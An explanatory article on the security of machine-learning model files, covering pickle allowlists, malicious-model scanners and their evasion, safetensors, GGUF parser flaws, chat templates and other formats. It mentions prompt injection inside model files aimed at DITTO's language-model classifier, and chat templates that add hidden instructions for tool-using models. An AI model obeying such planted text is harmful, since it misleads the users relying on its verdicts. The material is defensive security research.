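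PyTorch has to keep its built-in allowlist short because any callable on it is available to every malicious file. PickleBall, a loader that Kellas and colleagues developed, avoids this problem with a separate allowlist, or policy, for each type of model. The user specifies the model's expected library and class, and PickleBall analyses the library's source code to work out which callables an object of that class needs. Publishers usually don't provide the program that trained and saved the model, but PickleBall does not need it.

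Each policy that PickleBall builds has two lists. The import list contains the callables that a file may put on the stack, and the invocation list contains the few that it may also call with REDUCE. A file can still use NEWOBJ to create an empty object from a class that is only on the import list.

1. It places the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether the class has a `__reduce__` method. If so, it adds the callable that the method returns to both lists, and adds the types of the callable's arguments and of any saved state to the queue.
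3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class to the import list only. It then adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty. Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process always ends.

The imaginary library from the previous section also has a `Model` class, which contains a `Tensor`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so the class goes on the import list, and its attribute type `Tensor` goes into the queue. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method, which returns the function that reads numbers from a file, so that function goes on both lists. Nothing in either class leads to `os.system`, so a file that tries to call it will fail.

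Python makes this analysis difficult because a program can give an object new attributes at any time. For instance, a trained model may contain leftover details about its training that aren't in the class definition. PickleBall therefore doesn't stop as soon as a file imports an unlisted callable. It replaces the callable with a harmless stub object and raises an error only if something later tries to use the stub. If the stub replaces only unneeded training details, the model still works.

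Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 benign models from 16 libraries. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall blocked every malicious file under every library's policy. The team also ran one task with each benign model and checked whether the result matched the one from ordinary pickle. The results matched for 201 models (79.8%) with PickleBall and 157 (62.3%) with `weights_only`, which also blocked every malicious file.

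| Library | Benign models tested | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (speech) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

All of PickleBall's advantage comes from four libraries whose models `weights_only` always rejects. These libraries supplied more than a third of the test models, which is why `weights_only` failed much more often in this test than in the survey of 1,426 repositories. An average user would probably gain less from PickleBall than the overall percentages suggest, but a Flair user would gain a great deal.

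PickleBall failed on 51 benign models, and 44 of those were YOLO models that refer to the same class by inconsistent names. Most of the others failed because a stub replaced something the model needed, or because the model opened a second pickle file while running. The stubs caused no hidden errors in the models that loaded. When the team ran those models on much larger sets of text, speech and images, they gave the same results as with ordinary pickle.

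Creating a policy for a library took a median of 14 seconds, and users need a new one only when the library changes. PickleBall's checks added an average of 2.62% to the time spent in the pickle loader. The comparison used a version of Python's pickle machine written in Python, but most programs use a faster one written in C, so the slowdown for someone who switches from ordinary pickle could be larger.

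PickleBall is not yet fully automatic. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each, because their analysis tool could not handle some Python features. The tool also could not fully analyze PyTorch's own code, so they supplemented its results with the `weights_only` allowlist. This probably explains why 14 of the 16 policies permit exactly 61 callables on the invocation list, although the models in the test never used more than 11. A bug in one of PyTorch's permitted functions could therefore affect PickleBall too.

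The perfect score against malicious files applies only to existing attacks. Those files called obviously dangerous functions, such as `os.system`, that no policy would include. An attacker who knew about PickleBall would look for a harmful combination of callables that the policy permits. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, but they did not try to build one, and they leave open whether one could work against PickleBall or `weights_only`.

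## Can scanners detect malicious model files?

Users who can't load a model with `weights_only` may have to use ordinary pickle. Many then rely on a scanner, a program that inspects a model file for signs of malicious code. Scanners catch most of the malicious models that researchers have collected from public sites. They do much worse against attackers who know how the scanners work, and some raise so many false alarms that a warning is only weak evidence of malicious code.

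### Static scanners

A static scanner examines a file without loading it, usually in four steps.

1. It finds the pickle data, unpacking an archive if necessary.
2. It reads the opcodes without executing them.
3. It lists the callables that the file would import.
4. It compares them with an allowlist, a denylist or both.

The only callable in a pickled date would be `datetime.date`, while the only one in the "hello world" demonstration from Python's documentation would be `os.system`, which scanners treat as dangerous.

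*DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) compares three open-source scanners that use these lists differently. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist. Fickling uses an allowlist. PickleScan uses both and also reports callables on neither list.

A scanner that uses a denylist misses any dangerous function its developers did not think of, while one that uses an allowlist flags every harmless function that nobody has added yet. Liu and colleagues consider a single allowlist for all machine-learning software impractical, because each library needs different functions and keeps changing. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan leaves unknown callables for the user to judge, but Liu and colleagues expect people to stop reading the warnings if they see many about harmless callables.

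A callable's name is also weak evidence of what a file does with it. Python's built-in `getattr`, for example, fetches part of an object by name. It can fetch a dangerous function, but many models need it to load normally. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in models on Hugging Face and identified none as malicious. The paper's scanner, MalHug, therefore extracts suspicious code from the file and traces how data moves through that code. It can flag code that reads system information and sends it over the network. It also searches for text patterns typical of malicious shell commands.

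### Dynamic scanners

A dynamic scanner loads the file and records what happens. Casey and colleagues' ModelTracer records Python function calls and system calls. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to another computer. ModelTracer looks for a short list of suspicious events, such as a network connection or the start of a new program.

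This approach avoids the problem of finding the pickle data, because the real loader does that. But the scanner has to run any malicious code in the file, so it needs an isolated computer or container. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because they considered it unsafe to run locally. A dynamic scanner also records only what happens during that run, so malicious code could evade it by waiting, or by checking for signs of a test environment and doing nothing.

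### What Hugging Face runs on uploads

Hugging Face checks uploaded files with the antivirus program ClamAV, the malware-checking service VirusTotal, a scanner that lists the imports in pickle files, and tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, according to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026).

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 model repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found that 929 (9.3%) contained files that need pickle. This is far below the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025, but that survey also included older repositories, so the difference doesn't measure how quickly publishers are abandoning pickle.

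The 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle-based files, with these results from Hugging Face's pickle scanner:

| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 685 |

The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found that they were false alarms. Most were fine-tuned versions of the YOLO image models, which use `getattr` during loading. The researchers also found nothing malicious in the 685 files without a result. They did not report a similar inspection of the "safe" and "caution" files, so the number of malicious files the scanner missed is unknown.

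Scanners can also be slow to recognise a new attack. Digregorio and colleagues describe a flaw in Keras, disclosed in early 2025, that let a model file run code while it loaded. Protect AI supplied Hugging Face with a detection rule for it, but other scanners on the site still missed examples of the attack weeks later.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

Liu and colleagues tested four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's online service. They used a set of analysis tools called PickleCloak to look for three kinds of weakness.

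Scanners have their own code for finding pickle data, and it doesn't always match the code in machine-learning libraries. A library may accept an archive inside another archive, or an old format that a scanner's developers overlooked. The researchers put an undisguised call to `os.system` in files for each of the 22 loading paths they had found. All four scanners missed it in 19 of them. The best scanner handled the other three, though not all of them completely. `os.system` was on the denylists, but the scanners never reached the data that contained it.

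**Malformed input.** Some loaders tolerate errors that make a scanner stop, so a slightly damaged archive may load normally on the victim's computer after the scanner has failed to read it. Liu and colleagues found nine such errors, seven of which defeated all four scanners. Six of the nine were in Python's standard library for zip files, which the scanners use but PyTorch does not. A scanner can reduce this danger by reporting a failed scan as a warning instead of a clean result.

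Many harmless-looking library functions pass their arguments to a more dangerous function. For instance, a function that interprets a setting may pass the text to `eval`, which runs it as Python code. A denylist that contains `eval` won't catch a file that names only the outer function.

To find such functions, the team searched Python's standard library and three popular packages: NumPy, SymPy and Pandas. A program first identified functions whose arguments could reach a dangerous operation. A language model then tried to write a working example for each, and an automatic test checked whether it worked. This produced 104 usable functions, and the researchers found another 29 by hand. Of these 133 functions, 68 could run arbitrary code, and most of the others could read or write files. Protect AI's service performed best, but it missed 89% of the functions. The other three scanners missed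 nearly all of them.

These percentages are for attacks that researchers designed to expose weaknesses, so they are a poor guide to how often scanners miss the malicious files already in circulation. Developers have also fixed some of the weaknesses. Protect AI updated its service after receiving the reports, and Keras closed one of the loading paths. Nvidia fixed one path in NeMo but postponed work on another because it could not fix the problem without making the software unusable.

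A later test suggests the hidden functions mainly defeat denylists. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) ran 57 of the PickleCloak files through several tools. PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none, while Fickling and PyTorch's `weights_only` mode caught all 57. An allowlist blocks an unfamiliar function even if nobody knows it is dangerous.

### ShadowPickle and the victim's Python installation

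ShadowPickle is a group of three attacks that need a Python package or an extra module on the victim's computer, as well as the model file. Pradhan and colleagues assume that the victim installs or downloads it by following the publisher's instructions.

- With an *existing package*, the model calls a function from a public package that can run code.
- With an *accompanying module*, the attacker publishes a Python file beside the model, and the model calls a function in it.
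- With a *replaced class*, the attacker's package changes a standard Python class that scanners trust. The model file names only the trusted class, but on that computer the name now refers to the attacker's code.

The team made 1,000 malicious models of each kind and tested them, along with 3,000 benign models, on four open-source scanners and `weights_only`.

| Tool | Existing package: detected | Accompanying module: detected | Replaced class: detected | Benign models flagged |
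|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| `weights_only` | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The paper reports a 63% evasion rate for the replaced class, averaged across the five tools, which together missed 3,140 of 5,000 tests. An attacker's chance of evading detection depends on the tool, since PickleScan and ModelScan missed every file and Fickling missed none. However, Fickling also flagged 94% of the benign models, which makes its perfect detection less impressive.

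The paper's count of ten scanners includes five that run on Hugging Face, where the researchers uploaded only a few sample files. None of the five flagged the replaced class, although Hugging Face's pickle scanner marked the other two kinds as suspicious. The paper also claims success against four model-sharing sites, but only Hugging Face scanned the files. OpenCSG's scanner did not check them, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models.

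Pradhan and colleagues say their attack is the first known to evade `weights_only`. In their test, 961 of the 1,000 replaced-class models evaded it. However, the attack works only if the victim has already installed the attacker's package, because an intact Python installation does not contain the altered class that the model file relies on.

Installing the package is dangerous even without the model file, since its code runs on import. The researchers argue that victims might well install it, since some publishers list the packages a model needs in a `requirements.txt` file. They found 31 such files in the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories, or about 1%. The attack is therefore better evidence that these packages need checking than that PyTorch's allowlist is flawed. The researchers also modified `weights_only` and Fickling to check for tampering with the Python installation,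 which improved detection.

### DITTO's use of context

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tries to judge how a file uses a callable instead of relying on its name.

1. It lets the machine-learning library open the file as usual, then intercepts the pickle data before the pickle machine runs it. DITTO therefore examines the data that the library would really load.
2. It imitates the pickle machine. Where the file would import or call something potentially dangerous, DITTO records the operation without carrying it out.
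3. It removes routine steps from the record and keeps those connected to suspicious callables. This shortens the record by 89% on average.
4. A language model reads the rest and decides whether the file is rebuilding a model or attacking the computer.

In one YOLO model, for example, DITTO recorded `getattr` fetching an ordinary method of the object-detection component. The language model correctly classified this as harmless, but PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged the file.

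The researchers tested the four scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious models.

| Scanner | Files scanned successfully | Benign models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns include only files that the scanner could read, which makes the older tools look better than they are. For example, the test set contained seven of Liu and colleagues' unusual loading paths, and in an earlier test by the same team, none of the three older scanners could read them. These failures lower the first percentage but don't count as missed attacks.

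DITTO's perfect detection rate also calls for some caution. All but nine of the malicious models came from the collection that Kellas and colleagues used, so most were known attacks. The result also depends on the language model, since DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models when it used GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A malicious file can also contain text meant to make the language model classify the file as safe. This kind of prompt injection failed against the default model in a preliminary test, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. DITTO provides its record of suspicious operations, so an expert can check the verdict.

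Each scan took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the other tools. The extra time matters little to a user checking one download, but it adds up for a site with millions of models.

### Lifecycle-aware dynamic analysis

In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues described RE-MOAT, a dynamic scanner with an allowlist of actions instead of callables. It relies on models built with the same library interacting with the operating system in similar ways. For example, loading a PyTorch model from disk normally involves reading certain files and reserving memory, but not contacting a remote server.

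RE-MOAT has a separate allowlist for each library and each stage of a model's use, such as loading it or making predictions. To build these lists, the researchers ran 600 benign models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They examined each new action by hand before permitting it. The final lists contained only 27 different entries. During a scan, RE-MOAT lets the library finish its normal start-up, then traces the system calls while the model loads or makes a prediction. It reports any action that isn't on the relevant list.

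In its first test, RE-MOAT detected all 31 sample exploits without rules for any particular flaw. Four of them targeted a Keras weakness that was not yet public. Some of the attacks act only when the model makes a prediction, so a scanner that stopped after loading the model would miss them.

The researchers then used RE-MOAT to scan 77,974 model files from Hugging Face while the files were loading. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious, which is strong evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The team inspected only the flagged files, so we don't know how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed. The researchers had also excluded 10,815 files that needed additional software to run.

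A smaller comparison, using 334 models from Kellas and colleagues' collection, shows how much a detection rate can depend on the definition of "malicious". By the original labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious models, or 26.2%. Digregorio and colleagues argue that these 21 files do no harm to the computer. Eighteen of them only use `eval` to print a message or do something similar. After the team relabelled the 21 as benign, RE-MOAT had no misses and no false alarms. Someone measuring damage might accept the new labels, but a user who wants to know about any unexpected code in a model would prefer the old ones.

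RE-MOAT has no special protection against code that detects monitoring and hides its behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues know of no model in circulation that does this, but Pradhan and colleagues put code that checks for a virtual machine in some of their test files. Across ten scanners, this code was the hardest of their payloads to detect.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious models are rare. The best-known count comes from Zhao and colleagues, who ran MalHug for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the financial technology company Ant Group. MalHug found 91 malicious models among the 705,991 openly accessible ones they analysed. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras. Some of the 91 were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm.

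Suppose a site has 760,000 models, 91 of which are malicious, and a scanner detects 95% of the malicious models but wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones.

- It correctly flags about 86 malicious models (95% of 91).
- It wrongly flags about 7,599 benign models (1% of 759,909).
- Of its 7,685 alarms, 86 are real, which is about 1.1%.

With the 705,991 models that MalHug actually analysed, about 1.2% of alarms would be real. Even a scanner that caught all 91 malicious models would raise more than 50 false alarms for every real one if it had DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%. For half its alarms to be real, it could flag only about one benign model in 8,000.

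A test with 959 benign models is too small to measure such a low rate. RE-MOAT's test on Hugging Face was large enough to be informative, and it raised no false alarms, which is probably the most encouraging result for any of these scanners. However, the true number of malicious models is uncertain, because MalHug may have missed some and its count dates from July 2024.

### How much a clean scan should reassure a user

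In the MalHug data, about one model in 7,800 was malicious. If the imaginary scanner passed a model chosen at random from that collection, the chance that the model was malicious would fall to about one in 150,000. That would be a useful reduction if the scanner missed malicious models at random.

Attackers can download PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, test their own file, and change it until one of these scanners finds nothing. A clean result from that scanner is then no evidence that the file is safe. A second scanner helps most if it works differently, since two scanners that use denylists may both omit the same dangerous function. Users should also keep `weights_only` on whenever the model allows it, whatever the scanner reports.

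A clean result covers only the data that the scanner read. Users should check that the scan finished, because a missing result can look much like a clean one. The result for a weights file also doesn't cover Python code elsewhere in the repository, or packages that the publisher asks users to install.

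## Do data-only formats such as safetensors remove the risk?

A data-only format stores numbers and descriptions and has no instruction to call code. The best-known example is safetensors, which Hugging Face created to replace pickle for storing PyTorch weights. It removes the main danger of pickle, which is that a file can make the loader run a function. Some risk remains, because the loading software may have bugs and many language models come with a chat template, which is a small program.

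### A safetensors file, byte by byte

Hugging Face's *Safetensors* divides a file into three parts: the length of the header, the header, and the tensor data. For example, a file that stores a single tensor called `test`, a 2×2 grid of the 32-bit floating-point numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, is 88 bytes long.

| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 64 bytes long (40 in hexadecimal) |
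| 8 to 71 | JSON text, then four spaces | The name, number type, shape and location of each tensor |
| 72 to 87 | `00 00 80 3F`, `00 00 00 40`, `00 00 40 40`, `00 00 80 40` | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The JSON text is `{"test":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`. It has 60 characters, and the software that writes the file adds spaces until the length is a multiple of eight. The offsets count from the start of the tensor data, so this tensor occupies bytes 0 to 15 of that data. A header may also have a `__metadata__` entry, which can contain only text.

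Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, the source code of the standard loader, checks the file before it returns any tensor.

1. It reads the header length and rejects anything over 100 million bytes or longer than the file itself.
2. It parses the header as JSON and rejects number types it doesn't know.
3. It puts the tensors in order of their offsets. The first must start at 0, and each of the others must start where the previous one ends.
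4. It works out each tensor's size from its shape and number type. Here, 2 × 2 × 32 bits is 128 bits, or 16 bytes, which matches the offsets. The loader stops if the result is too large for the computer's integers.
5. It adds up the three parts, 8 + 64 + 16, and compares the total with the file's real length of 88 bytes. Extra data at the end makes the load fail.

The same arithmetic works for a real model. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows part of the header for GPT-2, an early language model. One tensor has 768 numbers of 32 bits (4 bytes) each, and its offsets are 223,154,176 and 223,157,248. The difference is 3,072 bytes, which is 768 × 4. A program can fetch this header with two small requests, without downloading the roughly 548 MB of weights.

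The publisher can give a tensor any name, but the loader uses the name only as a label. Unlike pickle, safetensors has no opcodes that look up callables by name, so loading a tensor called `os.system` would not call that function. The number type must come from a fixed list, the shape and offsets are whole numbers, and the loader copies the remaining bytes into tensors. Another program could run text from `__metadata__` as code, but that would be a flaw in that program.

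An attacker can also hide malware in the weights. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, mention earlier experiments that did this with little effect on a model's performance. Loading the weights doesn't run the malware, because another program on the victim's computer would have to extract and start it.

### The security audit

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library in 2023. Two consultants examined it for a week. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten problems: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one of undetermined severity. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* emphasizes that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but acknowledges that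 nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

In one medium-severity problem, the loader accepted extra data after the last tensor, so an attacker could make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. One program might open it as a harmless safetensors model while another opened it as a malicious Keras model. The auditors demonstrated this with their own report, which was both a PDF and a zip archive containing four sample polyglots. Hugging Face added the check in step 5 to prevent this.

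Different loaders can also read the same file differently. If a header lists a tensor name twice, the standard loader rejects it, but Python's JSON parser keeps the second entry and some others keep the first. Two programs could then load different weights, so someone might test one model and deploy another. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON with a binary header in a future version. Hugging Face instead made the documentation more precise. Its standard loader still doesn't enforce the documented rule that the header must start with `{`, so a stricter loader could reject a file that this one accepts.

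By the end of April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems. It left the tenth, which concerned empty tensors, because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

The problem that the auditors could not rate matters most to users with old models. The script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors opened them with ordinary pickle, so a malicious file could run code during the conversion. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a request for confirmation. HiddenLayer, a security company that studied Hugging Face's online conversion service, also considers the conversion, not the format, to be the weak point. Anyone converting a stranger's pickle file should load it with `weights_only` or use an isolated machine. Users don't face this problem with a safetensors file that someone else has already converted.

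### GGUF files

GGUF is the format used by llama.cpp, a C and C++ program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The format dates to August 2023, according to *GGUF*, a glossary entry by the image-recognition software maker Ultralytics. A single file contains everything needed to run a language model, including the tokenizer and the chat template. Publishers usually compress the weights to between two and eight bits each.

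ggml's *gguf.md* is the format's specification. Under its rules, the same grid of four numbers, with one metadata entry to name the model's design, would look like this:

| Part | Length in bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 24 | The letters GGUF, the format's version, the number of tensors (1) and the number of metadata entries (1) |
| Metadata | 45 | The key `general.architecture`, a code meaning "text", and the value `llama` |
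| Tensor description | 44 | The name `test`, two dimensions of size 2, a code for 32-bit floats, and the offset 0 |
| Padding | 15 | Zeros, so that the tensor data starts at a multiple of 32 |
| Tensor data | 16 | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

Like safetensors, GGUF has no instruction to import or call a function, but its metadata is more complicated. A value can be one of 13 types, including strings and arrays, and arrays can contain other arrays. Each string or array starts with its length, which the parser (the code that reads the file) has to check before using.

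### Memory errors in parsers

A missing check can matter much more in C and C++ than in Rust, the language of the standard safetensors loader. Suppose a program adds 200 and 100 using an 8-bit integer, which can only hold values up to 255. The count restarts at 0 after 255, so the result is 44. If the program reserves 44 bytes of memory and then copies in 300, it overwrites the memory next to them. Real programs use much larger integers, but a malicious file can declare sizes large enough to cause the same error.

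INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a memory error in llama.cpp's GGUF parser. The parser reserved too little memory and then wrote at least 528 bytes past the end of the reserved space. Those bytes came from the model file, so an attacker could choose them. The flaw has a severity score of 7.8, and build b8146 fixes it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), the US government's record, classes it as an integer overflow and a heap overflow (the heap is memory that a program reserves while it runs).

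The auditors had found a similar mistake in safetensors. A size calculation could overflow, which let an invalid file pass the checks. Because Rust checks each access to a block of data, a malicious file could crash the program but could not make it read or write beyond the block.

Fixing one GGUF flaw has not always fixed related ones. CVE-2026-27940 bypassed the fix for an earlier overflow that, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-53630*, allowed reads and writes outside the intended memory. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes another overflow, in which llama.cpp could calculate a size of 4 MB for a tensor that needed exabytes, and mentions potential remote code execution. In May 2026, oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026) listed further weaknesses in the GGUF parsers and rated one critical, but the ratings are the reporter's own.

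Other files that llama.cpp reads can cause similar problems. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) concerns saved copies of a model's working memory that the program uses to resume a conversation. An attacker needs permission to write to the folder that holds them, so publishing a model wouldn't be enough.

Like the memory errors in `weights_only`, these flaws are harder to exploit than ordinary pickle, and an attack may work only on certain builds of llama.cpp. Users can remove a known GGUF flaw by updating llama.cpp, whereas updating Python doesn't make ordinary pickle safe.

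### Chat templates

A chat template might write the speaker's role before each message in a conversation. Most publishers write templates in Jinja, a language Python developers also use to build web pages. Jinja has loops, conditions and expressions, so a template is a small program even when it is stored in a data-only file.

In 2024, a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, ran these templates without restrictions. The flaw, CVE-2024-34359, worked as follows:

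1. The user loaded a GGUF file, and the library read the chat template from its metadata.
2. The library passed the template to Jinja's ordinary engine.
3. When the user started a conversation, the engine ran the template to lay out the messages.
4. A malicious template could start from a harmless Python object, follow its internal links to other parts of Python, and reach a function that runs commands.

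The weights played no part in this attack, and neither did any memory error.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.2.72 by switching to Jinja's sandboxed engine, which checks each attribute a template tries to read and each function it tries to call. It blocks the internal links in step 4 and also stops the template from changing lists and dictionaries. Ordinary templates still work because they mostly read messages and produce text.

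The sandbox limits what a template can do inside Python, but it doesn't isolate the program from the computer. Jinja's developers have since closed two ways out of it, in versions 3.1.5 and 3.1.6, so users need to keep Jinja up to date too. A template can also do harm without leaving the sandbox. For instance, it could add hidden instructions to the text the model reads, which might matter if the model can use tools.

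A model with safetensors weights can still come with a chat template. The repository usually keeps the template in a separate text file, and Hugging Face's Transformers library runs it in the same kind of sandbox.

### Formats that include a computation graph or code

Running a model requires both its weights and a description of the calculations to do with them. With safetensors, that description comes from a library such as Transformers, or sometimes from Python files stored beside the weights. Other formats store it as a computation graph, which is a list of operations and the connections between them. The danger depends on what those operations can do.

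**Keras.** A Lambda layer lets a developer put any Python function into a Keras network, and Keras saves the function's compiled code with the model. Before version 2.13, a malicious model could use this to run code (CVE-2024-3660). Version 2.13 introduced `safe_mode`, which is on by default and rejects Lambda layers that contain Python code. Nabeel and Starov see attacks through Lambda layers as increasingly impractical, but researchers found four ways around `safe_mode` in 2025 alone:

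- In CVE-2025-1550, the model's configuration could name a Python function, and Keras would import and call it. This resembles what pickle does with GLOBAL and REDUCE.
- In CVE-2025-8747, a file could misuse functions inside Keras itself, which the repair for the previous flaw still trusted.
- In CVE-2025-9906, a file could call the Keras function that turns `safe_mode` off.
- In CVE-2025-9905, Keras ignored `safe_mode` for models in the older HDF5 format and gave no warning.

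Keras 3.11.3 fixes all four. Pickle scanners had a similar problem, since blocking a few dangerous functions left others available.

SavedModel, a format used by Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, stores a graph of TensorFlow operations. Most of these operations do arithmetic, but some can read files or use the network. Nabeel and Starov point out that TensorFlow's security documentation describes models as programs.

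The researchers looked for less obvious operations that an attacker could misuse. They used a language-model agent to search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for functions that remain in a saved model and can read or write files, or send or receive data. They checked the results by hand and listed seven examples: two that read files, two that write them, two that send data and one that receives it. One of the seven normally prints text for the developer but can also add text to a file.

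The researchers then built two demonstrations around a toy model that fits a straight line. One reads a private file and sends it to another computer when the user asks for a prediction. The other downloads a program and saves it to the user's disk. SavedModel has no operation that starts a program directly, so this attack relies on the user's shell to run the file later.

The evidence is stronger for the individual operations than for the complete attacks. Both demonstrations use an operation that calls a Python function, and TensorFlow's documentation warns that a saved graph does not include that function's code, so the examples may fail on another computer. Nabeel and Starov say current scanners miss such models, but they give neither a total number of dangerous operations nor a detection rate for their proposed scanner.

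The **ONNX** format lets developers move a model between machine-learning libraries. Its standard operators only do calculations, and a custom operator needs code that the user has installed separately. Most of the known problems are in the surrounding tools. An ONNX file cannot exceed 2 GB, so a larger model keeps its weights in separate files and records their locations. Older versions of the ONNX library did not check those locations properly, so a malicious model could make the library read files outside the model's folder (CVE-2022-25882). A later flaw, CVE-2024-5187, let a downloaded archive overwrite files elsewhere on the disk, which can lead to code execution if one of them is a program or a startup script.

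A TorchScript file contains a program in a restricted form of Python, which PyTorch runs with its own interpreter. Some PyTorch operations can read or write files, so users should treat a TorchScript model as a program from its publisher. For the same reason, it was risky that `torch.load` once passed TorchScript files to a separate loader despite `weights_only=True`, which is the likely cause of CVE-2025-32434.

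In its early comparison of formats, Hugging Face marked HDF5, SavedModel and ONNX as safe, although the author called this a personal and probably biased view. The rating is reasonable for ONNX's standard operators but too generous for SavedModel and for Keras models in HDF5 files, which can contain Lambda layers.

| Format | What it can express | Known routes to code execution | What converting to safetensors loses |
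|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object | Calls to functions named in the file | Custom objects and most training state |
| Safetensors | Tensors and text labels | None found in the 2023 audit of the library | Nothing |
| GGUF | Tensors, settings, tokenizer and chat template | Parser memory errors and unrestricted templates | The convenience of a single file |
| Keras | Layers, settings and Python functions | Lambda layers and functions named in the configuration | The network's design and any Lambda functions |
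| SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations | Operations that write files which another program later runs | The graph |
| ONNX | A graph of mostly numerical operators | Flaws in tools that handle archives, and unsafe custom operators | The graph and the ability to run without the original library |
| TorchScript | A program in restricted Python | Operations that write files, and loader flaws | The program |

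When conversion removes a graph or program, the user has to get the same calculations from somewhere else. If a well-known library already supports the model's design, conversion takes little extra work. Otherwise the user may need Python code from the publisher, which brings back much of the risk.

### How widely publishers use safetensors

Safetensors spread partly because it is fast. The loader can read one tensor without reading the rest of the file, which helps when several processors share a large model. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, a large multilingual language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds instead of ten minutes. After the audit, Transformers began installing safetensors automatically and later made it the default format for saving models. The format joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces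 Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) called it one of the most widely adopted formats of its kind but gave no percentage.

The available surveys mostly count pickle files, so they measure the adoption of safetensors only indirectly. In Kellas and colleagues' survey of popular Hugging Face repositories from March 2025, 44.9% contained pickle, but only 21% relied on it entirely. The rest offered an alternative or had no pickle. Pickle can therefore look common or fairly rare, depending on how repositories with several formats are counted. yashchhabria, who helped develop the open-source model scanner ModelAudit, has written that about 45% of popular models "still" use pickle, but this is apparently the same survey result, not newer evidence.

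The age of the repositories also matters. Qin and colleagues' much lower figure for pickle, 9.3%, covers only repositories created after safetensors became the default in Transformers. Some of the remaining 90.7% may have offered only GGUF or another format instead of safetensors.

Both surveys left out nearly all of Hugging Face. Each covered fewer than 17,000 repositories, while Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, put the site's total at around 2.1 million models in January 2026. The share of the whole site that uses safetensors depends almost entirely on little-used models, which include experiments and abandoned uploads. If 80% of 10,000 popular repositories used safetensors but only 40% of 990,000 others did, the share for the whole site would be 40.4%. The 80% figure would be more useful to someone choosing among well-known models,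 while a company that scans every upload would need the 40.4% figure.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature can show whether anyone has changed a model since its publisher signed it. The publisher calculates a checksum, a short value that changes if the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Users check the signature with the matching public key. This protects them if an attacker replaces the file on a download site or alters it during download.

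*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds signatures to safetensors as part of a system for distributing confidential models. The format encrypts the tensors but leaves the header readable, so software can find individual tensors without decrypting the whole file. The publisher signs the header, so changing a tensor's shape or offset invalidates the signature. The signed header also contains a value for checking each encrypted tensor, without which the signature would not reveal changes to the weights.

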